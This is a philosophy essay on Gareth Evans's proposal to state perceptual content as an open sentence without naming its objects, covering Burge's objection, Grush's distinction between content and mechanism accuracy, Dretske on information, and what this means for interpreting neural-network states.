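# Specifying the content of a perceptual state without naming its objects, and what follows for representation in artificial systems

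## Perceptual states, their objects and their content

Perception connects a person with particular things, and it also presents the world as being a certain way. When someone sees a red ball on a table, the ball helps cause her perceptual state, and it looks to her as though something red and round is in front of her. Philosophers call the way a state presents things its *content*. The content is the same whether or not things really are that way, so a person under a visual illusion is also in a state with content. Philosophers of perception have long debated how much the content has to do with the particular thing that caused the state. The same problem arises for artificial neural networks when researchers try to say what their internal patterns of activity represent.

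### Two balls that look the same

Suppose nobody can tell two red balls apart by looking. Anna looks at ball A in one room, and Ben looks at ball B in another, from the same distance and in the same light. Neither has ever seen the other's ball, yet things look the same to both of them. Do their perceptual states have the same content?

If content is a matter of how things look to be, the answer ought to be yes, since nothing in how things look separates Anna's state from Ben's. But now suppose someone paints ball A blue and rigs the lighting so that it still looks red to Anna. Her state is then inaccurate, and it doesn't help that ball B, two doors away, is still red. So ball A matters to Anna's state in a way that ball B does not, which might tempt one to put ball A into the content. (The temptation is resistible. Perhaps ball A matters only because it happens to be the ball in front of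 her.)

Speaks (2006), in *Types of perceptual content*, gives a version with a single viewer, who sees a man called Castor on Monday and his identical twin Pollux, in the same scene, on Tuesday. On the view that a content consists of the objects someone sees and the properties they appear to have, Monday's content contains Castor, Tuesday's contains Pollux, and the two contents differ. Anyone who thinks that experiences that feel the same must have the same content will find this hard to accept. Speaks adds a case in which the viewer hallucinates on Tuesday, so there is no second object to go into the content, though the experience is just like Monday's. Both objections depend on the premise that experiences that feel the same have the same content, which a defender of the view can reject.

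Much of the puzzle comes from conflating facts about Anna's state that can vary separately. Her state has many causes, including ball A, the lamp overhead, the light that reaches her eyes, the activity in her retinas and whoever put the ball on the table. But the state is *of* ball A alone, because A was the object her visual system had as input when it produced the state. An object with that role is the state's *source object*. (It is hard to explain why the ball has this role and the lamp does not, though in ordinary cases nobody doubts which object has it.) A separate fact about the state is that it presents things as red, round and straight ahead.

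Anna's and Ben's states have different source objects but, as far as either could tell, present things in the same way. Conversely, if Anna puts on tinted glasses, her state still has ball A as its source object, but the ball now looks purple. A hallucination of a ball presents something red and round but has no source object.

An account of a perceptual state's objects does not settle what its content is. Speaks points out that a philosopher can deny that perception has objects and still allow that it has content. Adverbialists, for example, think that to see something red is just to sense in a certain way, "redly", but they can still say that someone who senses redly is in a state with the content that there is something red here. Sense-datum theorists hold that people most directly perceive private mental items, but even they may want the content to be true or false of the perceiver's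 surroundings.

### When a state is accurate

The word "content" can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* distinguishes the contents of a bucket, which are the things inside it, from the contents of a newspaper, which are the information in its stories. The philosophers discussed here use the word in the newspaper sense. A newspaper that reports a warehouse fire does not contain the warehouse, and likewise Ball A is not part of the content of Anna's state merely because she sees it.

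Most of them then make the idea more precise using *accuracy conditions*, the conditions under which an experience would be accurate. On this approach, to state the content of Anna's experience is to state what would have to be true for things to be as they look to her.

People's judgements about particular cases support the view that experiences have accuracy conditions. If a fish looks blue to someone but is in fact red, most people will say that the experience itself is wrong and that it would have been right had the fish been blue. Experiences would then resemble beliefs, which are true or false according to whether their contents are. They would differ from hopes, since a hope that it will rain is not mistaken if it stays dry. A weaker argument for the view is that the senses can mislead people. Someone who looks into a mirror without knowing it, for example, may seem to see a red fish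 ahead when the fish is behind her. But many things mislead people without being accurate or inaccurate themselves. A car in the driveway can mislead a visitor into thinking that the neighbour is home, and nobody would call the car inaccurate.

This argument makes a case for accuracy conditions but leaves open much about what they are. The verdict about the fish concerns an object and a property, and it is not obvious how much else such verdicts can establish. In particular, they don't settle the case of Anna and Ben. One philosopher may say that Anna's state is accurate only if ball A is red (a singular view), and another that it is accurate if any red ball is in the right place (an existential view).

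Some naive realists, who hold that the ball itself is a constituent of Anna's experience, deny that the experience has any content. Charles Travis, for one, holds that experience only puts her surroundings before her, and that truth and falsity arise when she takes those surroundings to be one way or another.

### Names, variables and satisfaction

Gareth Evans's proposal about cases like Anna's uses a tool from logic that is easy to explain with the two balls.

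A *predicate* is an expression for a property or a relation, such as "Red". A *name* picks out one object; let "a" be a name for ball A. Put the two together and the result is the sentence "Red(a)", which is true if ball A is red and false if it isn't. Now take the name out and put the letter "x" in its place:

Red(x)

The "x" in "Red(x)" is a *variable*. It marks a place for an object but doesn't stand for any object by itself. "Red(x)" is therefore neither true nor false, much as "it is red" is neither true nor false when nobody has indicated what "it" is. Logicians call an expression like this an *open sentence*.

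One way to give an open sentence a truth value is to give its variable a value. An *assignment* pairs each variable with an object. Under an assignment that pairs "x" with ball A, "Red(x)" is true if and only if ball A is red, and when it is true, the ball *satisfies* the open sentence. The term comes from the logician Alfred Tarski, whose *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (1944) gives the example of snow, which satisfies the condition "x is white". He notes that satisfaction is a relation between an expression and the objects it deals with, whereas truth is a property of a sentence.

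The other way is to add a *quantifier*. "There is an x such that Red(x)", written ∃x Red(x), is an *existential quantification*, and it is true if at least one thing is red. It needs no assignment, and any red thing would make it true, whether ball A, ball B or a tomato in Peru.

In the quantified sentence the variable is *bound*, which means it is within the scope of a quantifier that uses the same letter. A variable outside the scope of any such quantifier is *free*. In "there is an x such that x is to the left of y", "x" is bound but "y" is free, so the expression is open and has no truth value until "y" gets a value or its own quantifier.

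It may look as though satisfaction is a roundabout way of talking about truth. Tarski had a reason for putting it first, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski’s Truth Definitions* explains. He wanted to work out the truth of long sentences from their parts. But the part that follows "for all x" or "there is an x such that" usually contains a free "x", so it is neither true nor false, and there is no truth value there to build on. What it does have is a class of assignments that satisfy it. The rules for the examples here run as follows:

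- An assignment satisfies "Red(x)" if and only if the object it gives to "x" is red.
- An assignment satisfies "Red(x) and Ball(x)" if and only if it satisfies "Red(x)" and also satisfies "Ball(x)".
- An assignment satisfies "there is an x such that Red(x)" if and only if there is some object that would satisfy "Red(x)" as the value of "x", with the values of all other variables left alone.

An assignment that gives ball A to "x" satisfies the open sentence "Red(x) and Ball(x)", because ball A is red and is a ball. An assignment that gives "x" a ripe tomato does not satisfy it, because the tomato is red but is not a ball. An assignment that gives "x" ball B does satisfy it. The open sentence is the same in all three cases, and only the value of "x" changes.

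Because "x" occurs twice in "Red(x) and Ball(x)", a single object has to be both red and a ball. "Red(x) and Ball(y)" is much weaker, since a tomato and a green tennis ball together satisfy it.

Variables also help with a detail of the twin case that is easy to pass over. Ball A and ball B are in different places, so if the content of each state included the actual spot where the ball lies, the contents would differ for that reason alone. But that isn't how things look. To Anna the ball looks to be a metre in front of her, and to Ben the ball looks to be a metre in front of him, and this is something their states have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on perception describes one way to capture it, which is to leave a gap in the content where the perceiver would go. In the notation used here the gap becomes a second free variable:

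x is red and x is a ball and x is a metre in front of y

Ball A and Anna satisfy this as the values of "x" and "y", and so do ball B and Ben. The same entry describes contents with a gap in place of the ball, which raises much harder questions. Few people would expect Anna's state to contain a description of Anna, but many feel that it has to contain something for the ball.

### Evans and the two questions

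Gareth Evans (1946–1980) was a British philosopher who studied and then taught at Oxford. In 1979 the university elected him Wilde Reader in Mental Philosophy. Grush recounts in *Introduction*, which opens a collection of papers on Evans, that Evans had to learn a good deal about empirical work on the mind to be eligible. He died of cancer at thirty-four, leaving his main book, *The Varieties of Reference*, unfinished. John McDowell edited it, and it came out in 1982.

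Much of the book depends on what Evans called Russell's Principle, that a person can think about an object only if she knows which object it is. Evans took this to mean that she must be able to distinguish it from all others. According to Grush, she can do so by knowing a description that fits only that object, by picking it out in perception, or by being able to recognise it and nothing else. Causal history alone is not enough, so Evans distinguished "of" from "about". Anna's state is *of* ball A simply because A was its source object, but a thought of hers is *about* ball A only if she can also single the ball out. She can't do this by recognising its appearance, since she would mistake ball B for it, but while she is looking at it she can single it out by its location.

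Evans proposed an open sentence for the content of a perceptual state, as he did for a photograph. "Red(x) and Ball(x)" would describe how things look to both Anna and Ben without naming either ball. But accuracy conditions seem to require something that can be true or false, and an open sentence is neither. So the first question is whether we can specify the content of a perceptual state without naming its source object and still have a content that makes the state right or wrong.

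The second question is what the answer would mean for a system whose inner states people are trying to interpret. The definition of an accuracy condition doesn't mention consciousness. The encyclopedia entry on perception allows that unconscious early stages of visual processing also have contents, provided that they carry information that can be accurate or inaccurate. Whether anything inside a neural network meets that requirement is a matter for argument and experiment. If something does, the twin case can be repeated with two copies of one network. One copy receives an image of ball A, the other an image of ball B, and the images match pixel for pixel. If nothing else differs, the two copies perform the same calculation and end in the same pattern of activity. An investigator with access only to that pattern could not tell which ball was in front of the camera. If the content includes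 the ball, she could examine every number in the network and still miss part of the content. She might find all of it there if an open sentence is enough, though she would have to look outside the network to learn which object it should fit.

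## Evans's proposal and the photograph

Evans makes his proposal on pages 122 to 129 of *The Varieties of Reference*, while describing the *informational system*, his name for the perception, memory and communication through which people gather, store and share information about the world. He wants to describe the states of this system before he turns to what thinking about an object requires. A camera is a good model for this purpose because it takes objects as input and produces something with content, and nobody supposes that it thinks.

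### A red ball on a yellow square

Suppose someone photographs a red ball on top of a yellow square. Evans writes the content of the photograph as an open sentence, which Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, quotes in full. With "∧" for "and", it reads:

Red(x) ∧ Ball(x) ∧ Yellow(y) ∧ Square(y) ∧ OnTopOf(x, y)

The formula has one variable for each object in the photograph, so a second ball in the corner would need a "z". The two objects satisfy the formula if "x" has the ball as its value and "y" has the square, but every part of it fails if those values are swapped.

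A bare list of features ("red, yellow, ball, square") would specify much less, because it would also fit a yellow ball on a red square. Openshaw (2018) makes a related point in *Singular Representation*. The states Evans has in mind present objects without specifying which ones, whereas a remark like "there's some red over there" might only place a feature in the surroundings.

Evans introduces the formula with the words "I shall suppose for the moment". The rest of the passage relies on this assumption, but it is a working assumption in a book he didn't live to finish, and it would be a mistake to treat it as his final view of perception, or even of photographs. Philosophers of pictures, including Gabriel Greenberg, have since discussed whether a picture's content can leave out its objects.

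The photograph is still a photograph of one particular ball. Evans explains this by saying that the product of a camera or similar mechanism is *of* whichever objects were its input at the time. He also describes these objects as the ones we have to compare the product with to judge how accurate the mechanism was at the time. Tyler Burge has argued that this makes the account incoherent, a charge that depends on what "accurate" applies to. Evans himself points out that he has said what makes the photograph a photograph of this ball without mentioning the ball in stating the photograph's content.

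Both descriptions refer to a particular time. If someone paints the ball blue the day after the shoot, that doesn't show a fault in the camera or the print, because the ball was red when the shutter opened.

### A swapped ball, a bad lens and a poor copy

Suppose that after the first shot someone replaces the ball with its twin on the same spot, and the photographer takes a second picture from the same tripod. The two prints look exactly alike. One formula gives the content of both, but they have different source objects. To find out which print is of which ball, one would have to learn something about how the photographer took them, such as which negative came first, because no inspection of the prints would reveal it.

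A bad lens makes a photograph's content wrong but doesn't change its source object. Suppose the ball is orange and the lens makes it come out red. The print is still of the orange ball, though that ball doesn't satisfy "Red(x)". This seems right, because we would discover that the lens is bad by comparing the print with the orange ball. Grush quotes a later sentence in which Evans applies the same test to informational states, saying that we have to compare their predicates with the source object to see how well the system has worked. If a tester could choose any ball for the comparison, almost every camera would pass, since there is usually a suitable red ball somewhere.

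It is harder to say what a copy of the photograph is a picture of. If someone puts the original print through an old colour copier that turns yellow into green, the content of the copy has "Green(y)" where the content of the print had "Yellow(y)". The copier's input was the print, so on a strict reading of the definition, the copy is a picture of a photograph. Most people would say that it is a picture of the ball and the square, but that answer requires treating the camera and the copier as a single mechanism whose input was the ball and the square.

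There may also have been no input at all. If light leaks into the camera and leaves a round red smudge on the film, the print may look like a photograph of a ball without being of anything. Evans also allows for informational states like this, which he says are "of nothing".

### Same content and same information

Evans can express what the print and its bad copy have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* quotes him as wanting to say that the informational states of two people "embody the same information" if they result from the same initial informational event. The word "initial" allows for intermediate steps between people, as the longer mechanism did for the copier. Suppose Anna sees the red ball on the yellow square and describes it to Clare over a crackling phone line, and Clare hears "chair" for "square". The content of Clare's state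 is then a red ball on a yellow chair. Her state and Anna's both result from Anna's seeing the ball, so they embody the same information. Millikan (2009), in *Contrast with Evans on Information-Based Thoughts*, quotes the rest of the sentence, in which Evans says that this holds even if the contents differ, since one state may represent the information "garbled in various ways".

Two states can also have the same content but embody different information. The photographs of the twin balls are an example, because they have the same content but originate in different events. This requires a slightly generous reading of Evans's sentence. Taken strictly, the sentence makes a common origin sufficient for two states to embody the same information, but not necessary. It needs to be necessary too, because otherwise the two photographs could embody the same information simply by looking alike, and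 whether states embody the same information would no longer depend on where they came from.

Grush describes two witnesses to different crimes. One sees Fat Tony hand the loot to Two-Gun Rathbone, and the other sees a similar exchange between two other gangsters. Each writes a report and blacks out the names. Both reports now read "X handed the loot to Y", so they have the same content even though they come from different crimes.

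This is an odd use of the word "information", since the information in a message is usually what the message tells people. Evans's use is closer to what an art dealer means by provenance. Millikan thinks he isn't clear about it. Evans refers his readers to the psychologist J. J. Gibson, for whom information is in the energy that reaches the senses, such as the light at the eye. He then writes about information that decays, comes out garbled or fails to fit its own object, which she finds "glaringly inconsistent" with Gibson's conception. She seems to be right about Gibson. But the photograph example doesn't depend on the reference to him, and removing it would leave the formula and the definition of "of" unchanged. Evans faces a more awkward question about what counts as one informational event. If two people look at the same ball at the same moment from opposite sides of the room, it isn't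 obvious whether that makes one event or two.

### The object is not whatever fits

Evans's formula is not a description that the mind uses to find its object. On a *description theory*, a thought is about whatever uniquely fits the description that the thinker has in mind. If Evans held such a theory, the photograph taken through the bad lens would be of whatever red ball was on a yellow square, provided there was exactly one, and not of the orange ball in front of the camera.

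Grush warns that readers often make this mistake, and he stresses that the predicates in an informational state may all be false of its object. He relates this to an example from Keith Donnellan. A man at a party sees a woman drinking water from a martini glass and says something about "the man drinking a martini". He is talking about the woman, though she isn't a man and has no martini, even if a man out of his sight fits the description perfectly. Evans agrees with Donnellan that the description doesn't select the object in such cases. One might therefore conclude that the causal link to the woman alone determines whom he is talking about.

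### The photograph model

Evans thinks this conclusion is wrong, and confusingly, he names it after photographs too. On page 78, well before the passage about the red ball, he describes the *photograph model* of mental representation, in which a mental state's causal history is enough to determine which object the state is about. He says the name is apt because a photograph's history is all that makes it a photograph of one object and not another.

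Evans rejects the model only for thoughts, which on his view require more than a causal link. He doesn't reject it for photographs or for the informational states that perception produces, and Openshaw calls it "rather apt" at that level.

According to Grush, Evans thinks the photograph model attracts people because they confuse two debates. In the debate about language, Saul Kripke argued that a speaker can refer to someone by name simply because her use of the name goes back through other speakers to that person, whatever she believes about him. In the debate about thought, David Kaplan and others argued that some thoughts need a causal link to their object. Evans accepts both claims. People arrive at the photograph model when they assume that a causal link is also sufficient for thought, as Kripke argued it is for names. The martini example doesn't support that assumption, because the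 man at the party has more than a causal link to the woman. He can see where she is, which gives him a way to single her out.

### Russell's Principle and the two steel balls

The further requirement is Russell's Principle, that a person can think about an object only if she can distinguish it from all others. Sacchi (2018), in *Modes of Presentation and Ways of Appearing*, emphasises that in perception this is a practical ability to attend to the object and keep track of it, and that it needn't involve knowing any particular fact.

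For Evans, the ability ultimately rests on whatever makes the object different from others of its kind. The number three differs from other numbers by its place in the series, and a statue differs from other statues at a given time by its location. This is why location matters so much to him for physical things.

When a thought depends on information from an object, Evans requires both a causal link between the object and the thinker's information and an ability to single out the object. The object she can single out must be the one her information came from. A thought that meets these requirements is *well grounded*.

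Openshaw retells Evans's main example of someone who has the link but not the ability. A man at an exhibition sees a large steel ball turning as it hangs from a point. Soon afterwards, a blow to the head destroys his memory of the visit. The next day he returns to the exhibition, believing it is his first visit, and sees a different but indistinguishable ball in the same place. Much later he reminisces about "that steel ball".

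Everything that he now remembers comes from the second ball, so on the photograph model he is thinking about the second ball. Most people would say so too. Evans denies it. The man couldn't pick out the second ball if someone showed him both, he doesn't know where it is, and he knows no fact that would separate it from the other. (If it occurred to him to think of it as "the ball that this memory comes from", he would have such a fact, but the example supposes that it doesn't occur to him.)

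Evans's verdict seems more plausible when we compare the case with a version without the amnesia. In that version, the man remembers both balls and believes nothing about one that he doesn't also believe about the other. If he tries to wonder whether "that ball" is in Warsaw, it is hard to see which ball he could be wondering about. The amnesia doesn't make him any better at telling the balls apart, so one might ask how a blow to the head could have made him able to think about one of them. A defender of the photograph model can reply that without the amnesia his memories come from two balls and nothing favours either, whereas after the blow his remaining memories come from only one.

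Evans still has to explain why people feel so sure that the man with amnesia is thinking about the second ball. He points out that people often read a speaker's larger aim into a particular state of mind. Someone walks into an office and says he would like to register a complaint, and the receptionist tells him, "Then you want to see Mr. X." The visitor has never heard of Mr. X and may have expected only to fill in a form. But the receptionist knows what the visitor is after and that Mr. X can provide it, so it is natural to credit the visitor with a desire about Mr. X. Similarly, people who remember something generally aim to think about whatever the memory came from. An onlooker who knows which ball that was will naturally say the man has that ball in mind.

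As Grush presents it, this account explains why theorists have the intuition, whether or not the man himself has any such aim. It shows only that the intuition could arise even if it were false. To show that it is false, Evans relies on a different argument, which Openshaw quotes. Evans finds it obscure how a mere difference in causal history could make two thoughts differ in content, since it need not affect anything the thinker is aware of. But a causal theorist may reply that thoughts can differ in ways the thinker doesn't notice. François Recanati, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares with Evans's, holds that people keep mental files on objects, and that a file refers to the object its information comes from, however badly the information fits that object.

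### Does the principle ask too much?

Many philosophers think that Russell's Principle rules out thoughts that people plainly have. In John Campbell's example, a woman sees tomato B in an angled mirror that she doesn't know is there. B looks to her to be at a spot behind the mirror, where an identical tomato, A, happens to be. Surely she can think about B as "that tomato". But if Evans requires her to have located B, he has to deny that she has this thought, because the place where she would say it is contains A instead. Openshaw makes the same objection with the example of a customer who sees a waiter in a restaurant mirror and briefly takes him to be on the wrong side of the room.

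Grush replies that Evans requires only the *ability* to locate the object. In one of Evans's examples, a person hears a beetle eating away inside a beam. She can't yet say where it is, but she can home in on it, and Evans counts this as enough. He says the same about a man who looks through prisms that shift or invert what he sees, as long as he keeps his eye on the object. Someone who watches a footballer on television has no comparable way to find him, and can think about him only through a description such as "the person these pictures come from". The woman with the tomatoes seems closer to the man with the prisms, because a step or two to the side would show her the mirror. Evans doesn't discuss anyone who is unaware of the trick, and Grush concedes that one could also read Evans as saying that the woman's thought fails.

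The reply deals with the mirror, I would say, if "ability" has a reasonably firm sense, but that is less clear than it looks.

A television viewer could also find the footballer, by phoning the broadcaster and travelling to where he is. Evans presumably wants to count looking and moving around as ways of finding an object, and to exclude detective work, but it is hard to say exactly where to draw the line between them.

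Duplicates cause another difficulty, because if the thinker must be able to tell an object from *all* other things, a single lookalike anywhere might seem to stop him from remembering it. Evans accepts that no ordinary power of recognition can rule out every duplicate, and he limits the requirement to the area the person would search. Someone who sees one sheep in a flock cough may be able to tell it from the others on the hillside. It doesn't matter that he would confuse it with a sheep across the valley, because he wouldn't look there. Openshaw still finds this too strict, since the person needs a good enough idea of where the sheep might have gone, and the lookalike's distance alone doesn't help him.

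Proper names are the hardest case for Evans. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, imagines a lecturer telling beginners that David Hume was an eighteenth-century empiricist philosopher. The students who are listening can now use the name to refer to Hume. Evans agrees that picking up a name is this easy, but he has to say that some of the students may be able to refer to Hume without being able to think about him. Sainsbury rejects that distinction.

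Evans replies that a person can refer to something without thinking about it. He describes a blindfolded person who points in some direction, with several people nearby, and says "That person is F". Her words may refer to whoever she is pointing at, though she has no idea who that is. Grush adds that a person can repeat a name from a sentence in a language she doesn't understand, and nobody would credit her with a thought about its bearer. Sainsbury grants that people sometimes merely mouth words, but he denies that they are doing so when they learn a name in the usual way. A student who uses "Hume" to refer to Hume has an intention about Hume, and to have an intention about a person is already to think about him. This seems a better objection than the mirror, because the students can't locate Hume by walking around the lecture hall.

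Sainsbury believes that Evans could give up his demanding account of thought with remarkably little effect on the rest of the book. But this would remove one reason for specifying content with an open sentence. Openshaw suggests that Evans keeps objects out of the content of informational states because of Russell's Principle. On this reading, if the content included the object, anyone who received the information could think about the object just by endorsing that information, even if she couldn't tell which object it was. A reader who rejects the principle can't use this argument, but she can still appeal to the two prints of the twin balls, which show things as being exactly the same way even though they are of different balls.

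## The accuracy of a mechanism and the accuracy of a content

Evans holds that a photograph can be of one particular ball and also have a content that can be specified without mentioning the ball. The American philosopher Tyler Burge thinks Evans's account of how this is possible contradicts itself. He argues this in a few sentences of *Origins of Objectivity* (2010, pp. 184–185), a book about what perception is and which creatures have it.

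### Burge's objection

Of Evans's two descriptions of a photograph's objects, Burge attacks the one on which they are what we have to compare the photograph with to judge the camera's accuracy. As Grush quotes him, he takes Evans to mean that a content is of an object only if one has to evaluate the content's accuracy by asking whether that object satisfies it. The argument then seems to run like this:

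1. A content is of a particular object only if one has to assess its accuracy against that object.
2. One has to assess a content's accuracy against a particular object only if some element of the content stands for that object.
3. Nothing in an open sentence such as "Red(x) and Ball(x)" stands for a particular object, and neither does anything in the existential sentence "there is something that is red and a ball".
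4. So a content of either form is not of any particular object.

Evans gives photographs and perceptual states contents like these and also holds that they are of particular objects, so he would be contradicting himself. (Burge includes the existential sentence because he believes Evans would accept it as another way to write the content. In the passage about the red ball on the yellow square, Evans gives only the open sentence.)

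Burge needs the second premise, though he doesn't state it explicitly, and it has some appeal. Take the bad lens that makes an orange ball come out red, and suppose there is a red ball in the next room. The sentence "there is something that is red and a ball" is true because of the ball next door, but anyone who checked it against the orange ball alone would wrongly conclude that it was false. The open sentence has a different problem, because the letter "x" doesn't indicate which value to choose for it. A name would solve both problems, since one can find out whether "Red(a)" is true by looking at ball A.

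Burge holds that every perceptual state has an element that, somewhat like a name, singles out a particular thing. Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, criticizes him for stipulating this instead of arguing for it.

The premise also seems to have counterexamples outside perception. Suppose a swimming pool gives each visitor a slip with a box to tick beside the words "can swim fifty metres". The slip has no space for a name, and visitors hand it to the lifeguard as they come in. If a man who can't swim ticks the box, his slip is wrong, even if the woman behind him can swim that far. The lifeguard has to check the slip against him, though nothing on it stands for him. She knows whom to check because she knows who gave it to her. Burge could answer that handing over the slip is a way of referring to oneself, like pointing at one's chest, and that this act is part of the complete representation.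 That may be so, but he then has to argue that something in perception corresponds to the act, and he can't show this just by inspecting the open sentence.

### The redacted witness report

Grush does not dispute the second premise, but he denies that Evans accepts the first. He points out that Evans's definition refers to judging "the accuracy of the mechanism", whereas Burge's paraphrase refers to evaluating the accuracy of a content. Grush agrees that the view in the paraphrase would be inconsistent, but says Evans never held it.

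To show that this is more than a quibble about wording, he uses the two witnesses whose redacted reports both read "X handed the loot to Y". The first saw Fat Tony and Two-Gun Rathbone, and the second saw Corky Sivella and Bootsie Tomasulo.

The first witness's report is accurate if it fits what happened between certain people. It fits what happened between Tony and Rathbone and what happened between Corky and Bootsie equally well. To judge whether she is a good witness, one has to compare her report with the exchange she saw. If Tony only shook Rathbone's hand, she has done badly, even though Corky was handing loot to Bootsie at the time.

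Grush marks the two senses with subscripts, "accurate-c" for the content and "accurate-m" for the mechanism, which in this case is the witness. Evans's definition of "of" uses only the accuracy of the mechanism, so it doesn't imply that the content's accuracy must always be assessed against the source objects. Grush thinks Evans's use of the word "accuracy" is a little unfortunate. He finds Evans's later wording, about how successfully the system has worked, clearer.

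This is a convincing reading of Evans's sentence. A reviewer of Burge's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also finds him uncharitable to Evans and others on points of detail. But the reviewer uses a different example from Evans, about whether a person can use a name without being able to think about its bearer, and believes Burge's wider criticism of these philosophers is devastating.

Another reason to think the contradiction is less serious than Burge suggests is that the ball would still have been the camera's input even if he were right about the comparison. Ordinarily, we have to compare the photograph with this ball rather than another because this ball was the input. Burge would have to show that an object can't be a mechanism's input unless the mechanism's product has an element that stands for it, and this looks much harder.

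### Definitions

Let "φ(x, y)" stand for any content with two free variables, such as "X handed the loot to Y". (φ is the Greek letter phi.)

*Content accuracy* is a relation between a content and some objects. The content φ(x, y) is accurate of the objects c and d, in that order, if and only if they satisfy it, meaning that φ(c, d) is true. This definition does not depend on where the content came from.

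*Mechanism accuracy* also depends on the source objects. Suppose a mechanism takes a and b as input on some occasion and produces the content φ(x, y), where "x" goes with a and "y" with b. The mechanism is accurate on that occasion if and only if φ(a, b) is true at that time.

So to assess the accuracy of a content, we can choose any objects and ask whether the content fits them, but for the accuracy of a mechanism, history has already determined the objects. The table lists the possible combinations for a witness who writes "X handed the loot to Y" after watching Tony and Rathbone.

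| | Some other pair satisfies the content | No other pair satisfies the content |
|---|---|---|
| Tony and Rathbone satisfy the content | Tony hands Rathbone the loot, and Corky hands loot to Bootsie. The witness is right. | Tony hands Rathbone the loot, and nobody else hands loot to anyone. The witness is right. |
| Tony and Rathbone do not satisfy the content | Tony shakes Rathbone's hand, and Corky hands loot to Bootsie. The witness is wrong, but her report fits Corky and Bootsie. | Tony shakes Rathbone's hand, and nobody hands loot to anyone. The witness is wrong, and her report fits nobody. |

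Although Corky and Bootsie don't affect whether the witness is right, they may affect what someone else concludes from her report. Suppose Tony and Rathbone only shook hands, and a detective has nothing but the redacted page and a list of the night's crimes. He will probably conclude that she saw Corky and Bootsie and described them perfectly.

The definition of mechanism accuracy has to say which variable goes with which object. Suppose Rathbone handed the loot to Tony, but the witness mixed them up and wrote "Fat Tony handed the loot to Two-Gun Rathbone". With the names blacked out, her report is "X handed the loot to Y", which is true of the two men if X is Rathbone and Y is Tony. If we could choose the order ourselves, her report would count as accurate despite her mistake. To catch the mistake, we have to know that Tony's name is under the first black bar.

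Evans's definition, as Grush quotes it, specifies which objects were the input but doesn't pair them with variables. For the photograph, the pairing is easy to supply. Light from the ball made one patch of the print red and round, and light from the square made another patch yellow, so "x" goes with the ball and "y" with the square. This pairing is a further fact about how the camera made the print, and it requires no names in the content.

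The definition also doesn't apply when there are no source objects, as with the red smudge from the light leak. The camera is obviously working badly, but the comparison Evans describes can't show this. One could add a rule that any output without source objects counts as a failure, which seems sensible for cameras but goes beyond what Evans says.

A mechanism can be accurate without being very useful. A cautious witness who only writes "X was somewhere near Y" will rarely be wrong.

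### A detector stuck on red

Evans writes about the accuracy of the mechanism at the time it produced the output, which suggests that he has a single occasion in mind. But when people ask whether a camera or a witness is any good, they usually want to know about more than one occasion. The natural measure, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, can be very misleading.

Suppose 100 balls, 90 red and 10 blue, go past two detectors one at a time. Each detector displays either "red" or "blue". One is broken and stuck on "red". The other works, but correctly identifies only 80% of the balls of each colour.

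| | Stuck detector | Working detector |
|---|---|---|
| Red balls for which the display is "red" | 90 | 72 |
| Red balls for which the display is "blue" | 0 | 18 |
| Blue balls for which the display is "blue" | 0 | 8 |
| Blue balls for which the display is "red" | 10 | 2 |
| Correct displays out of 100 | 90 | 80 |

The stuck detector scores ten higher. Each time a red ball goes past, the ball satisfies "Red(x)", so the detector meets the definition of mechanism accuracy on that occasion. But nobody could learn anything about a ball's colour from the detector, because its display would be the same whatever the colour was.

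Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, offers a way to describe what is missing. He starts from the mathematical theory of communication, in which one event carries no information about another if the two are statistically independent. One person's phone ringing, for instance, normally carries no information about whether a stranger's phone is ringing. The stuck display is likewise independent of the balls. The chance that the next ball is red is 90% before anyone looks at the display, and it is still 90% after someone looks and sees "red".

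The working detector's display does change the odds. It shows "red" for 74 balls, 72 of which are red, so a "red" display raises the chance of red from 90% to about 97%. It shows "blue" for 26 balls, 18 of which are red, so a "blue" display lowers the chance of red to about 69%. Engineers measure this dependence in bits, where one bit is what a person learns from the toss of a fair coin. Seeing a ball's color directly gives about 0.47 bits on average. Seeing only the working display gives about 0.10 bits, and seeing only the stuck display gives none.

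Even when the working detector displays "blue", the ball is probably red, because blue balls are so rare that the 18 misread red ones outnumber the 8 correctly read blue ones. A person who wanted to guess as many colours correctly as possible should therefore ignore the working detector and guess "red" every time. The stuck detector does this in effect, which is why it scores higher. But someone who wanted to find the blue balls would much prefer the working detector, because she could set aside the 26 balls it displayed as "blue" and have 8 of the 10 blue ones, whereas the stuck detector would find none.

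Dretske would deny that the working detector's "red" carries the information *that the ball is red*, because he requires the probability of red, given the display, to be exactly 1, and here it is 97%. He says that someone who draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones can't know it is red merely from what was in the bag. One reason he is so strict is that information should not be lost when it is passed on. If 90% were enough, a message could go through two links that were each 91% reliable, and the reliability of the whole chain could fall below 90%, so the information would be lost even though each link met the threshold. He accepts, though, that the *amount* of information one event carries about another depends on how strong the lawful connection between them is, and in this statistical sense the working detector carries information about colour.

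His example of a thermometer shows that a reading can be correct about something without carrying information about it. The thermometer reads 72°F, and his room and his neighbour's room are both at 72°F. The reading carries information only about his room, because it would have been lower if his room had been colder, but a change in his neighbour's room would not have affected it. Similarly, the stuck detector carries no information about the ball's colour even when the ball is red, because it would still have displayed "red" if the ball had been blue.

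The stuck detector also raises a problem for Evans's definition of "of". Suppose a faulty camera prints last week's picture of a cat whenever someone presses the shutter, and a photographer tries to photograph a ball with it. To judge how well the camera has just worked, one would compare the print with the ball, since the photographer wanted a picture of the ball. But the print is a picture of the cat. The object that produced an output is usually also the object one has to compare it with, but a bad enough fault can make them different. A defender of Evans could say that the camera recorded the cat accurately last week and only printed the picture late. That seems fair for the print, but it is less clear what he should say about the stuck display, which doesn't come from any earlier ball.

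### What Burge could still press

Grush's reply frees Evans from the contradiction, but it still requires comparing the content with the source objects. We have to check whether Tony and Rathbone satisfy what the witness wrote to decide whether she did well on the night. If they don't, Burge can fairly ask what has gone wrong. Grush answers that the mechanism has done badly. Burge could say that the perceiver's own state should be wrong as well, and that it would be strange for a theory of perception to leave this out.

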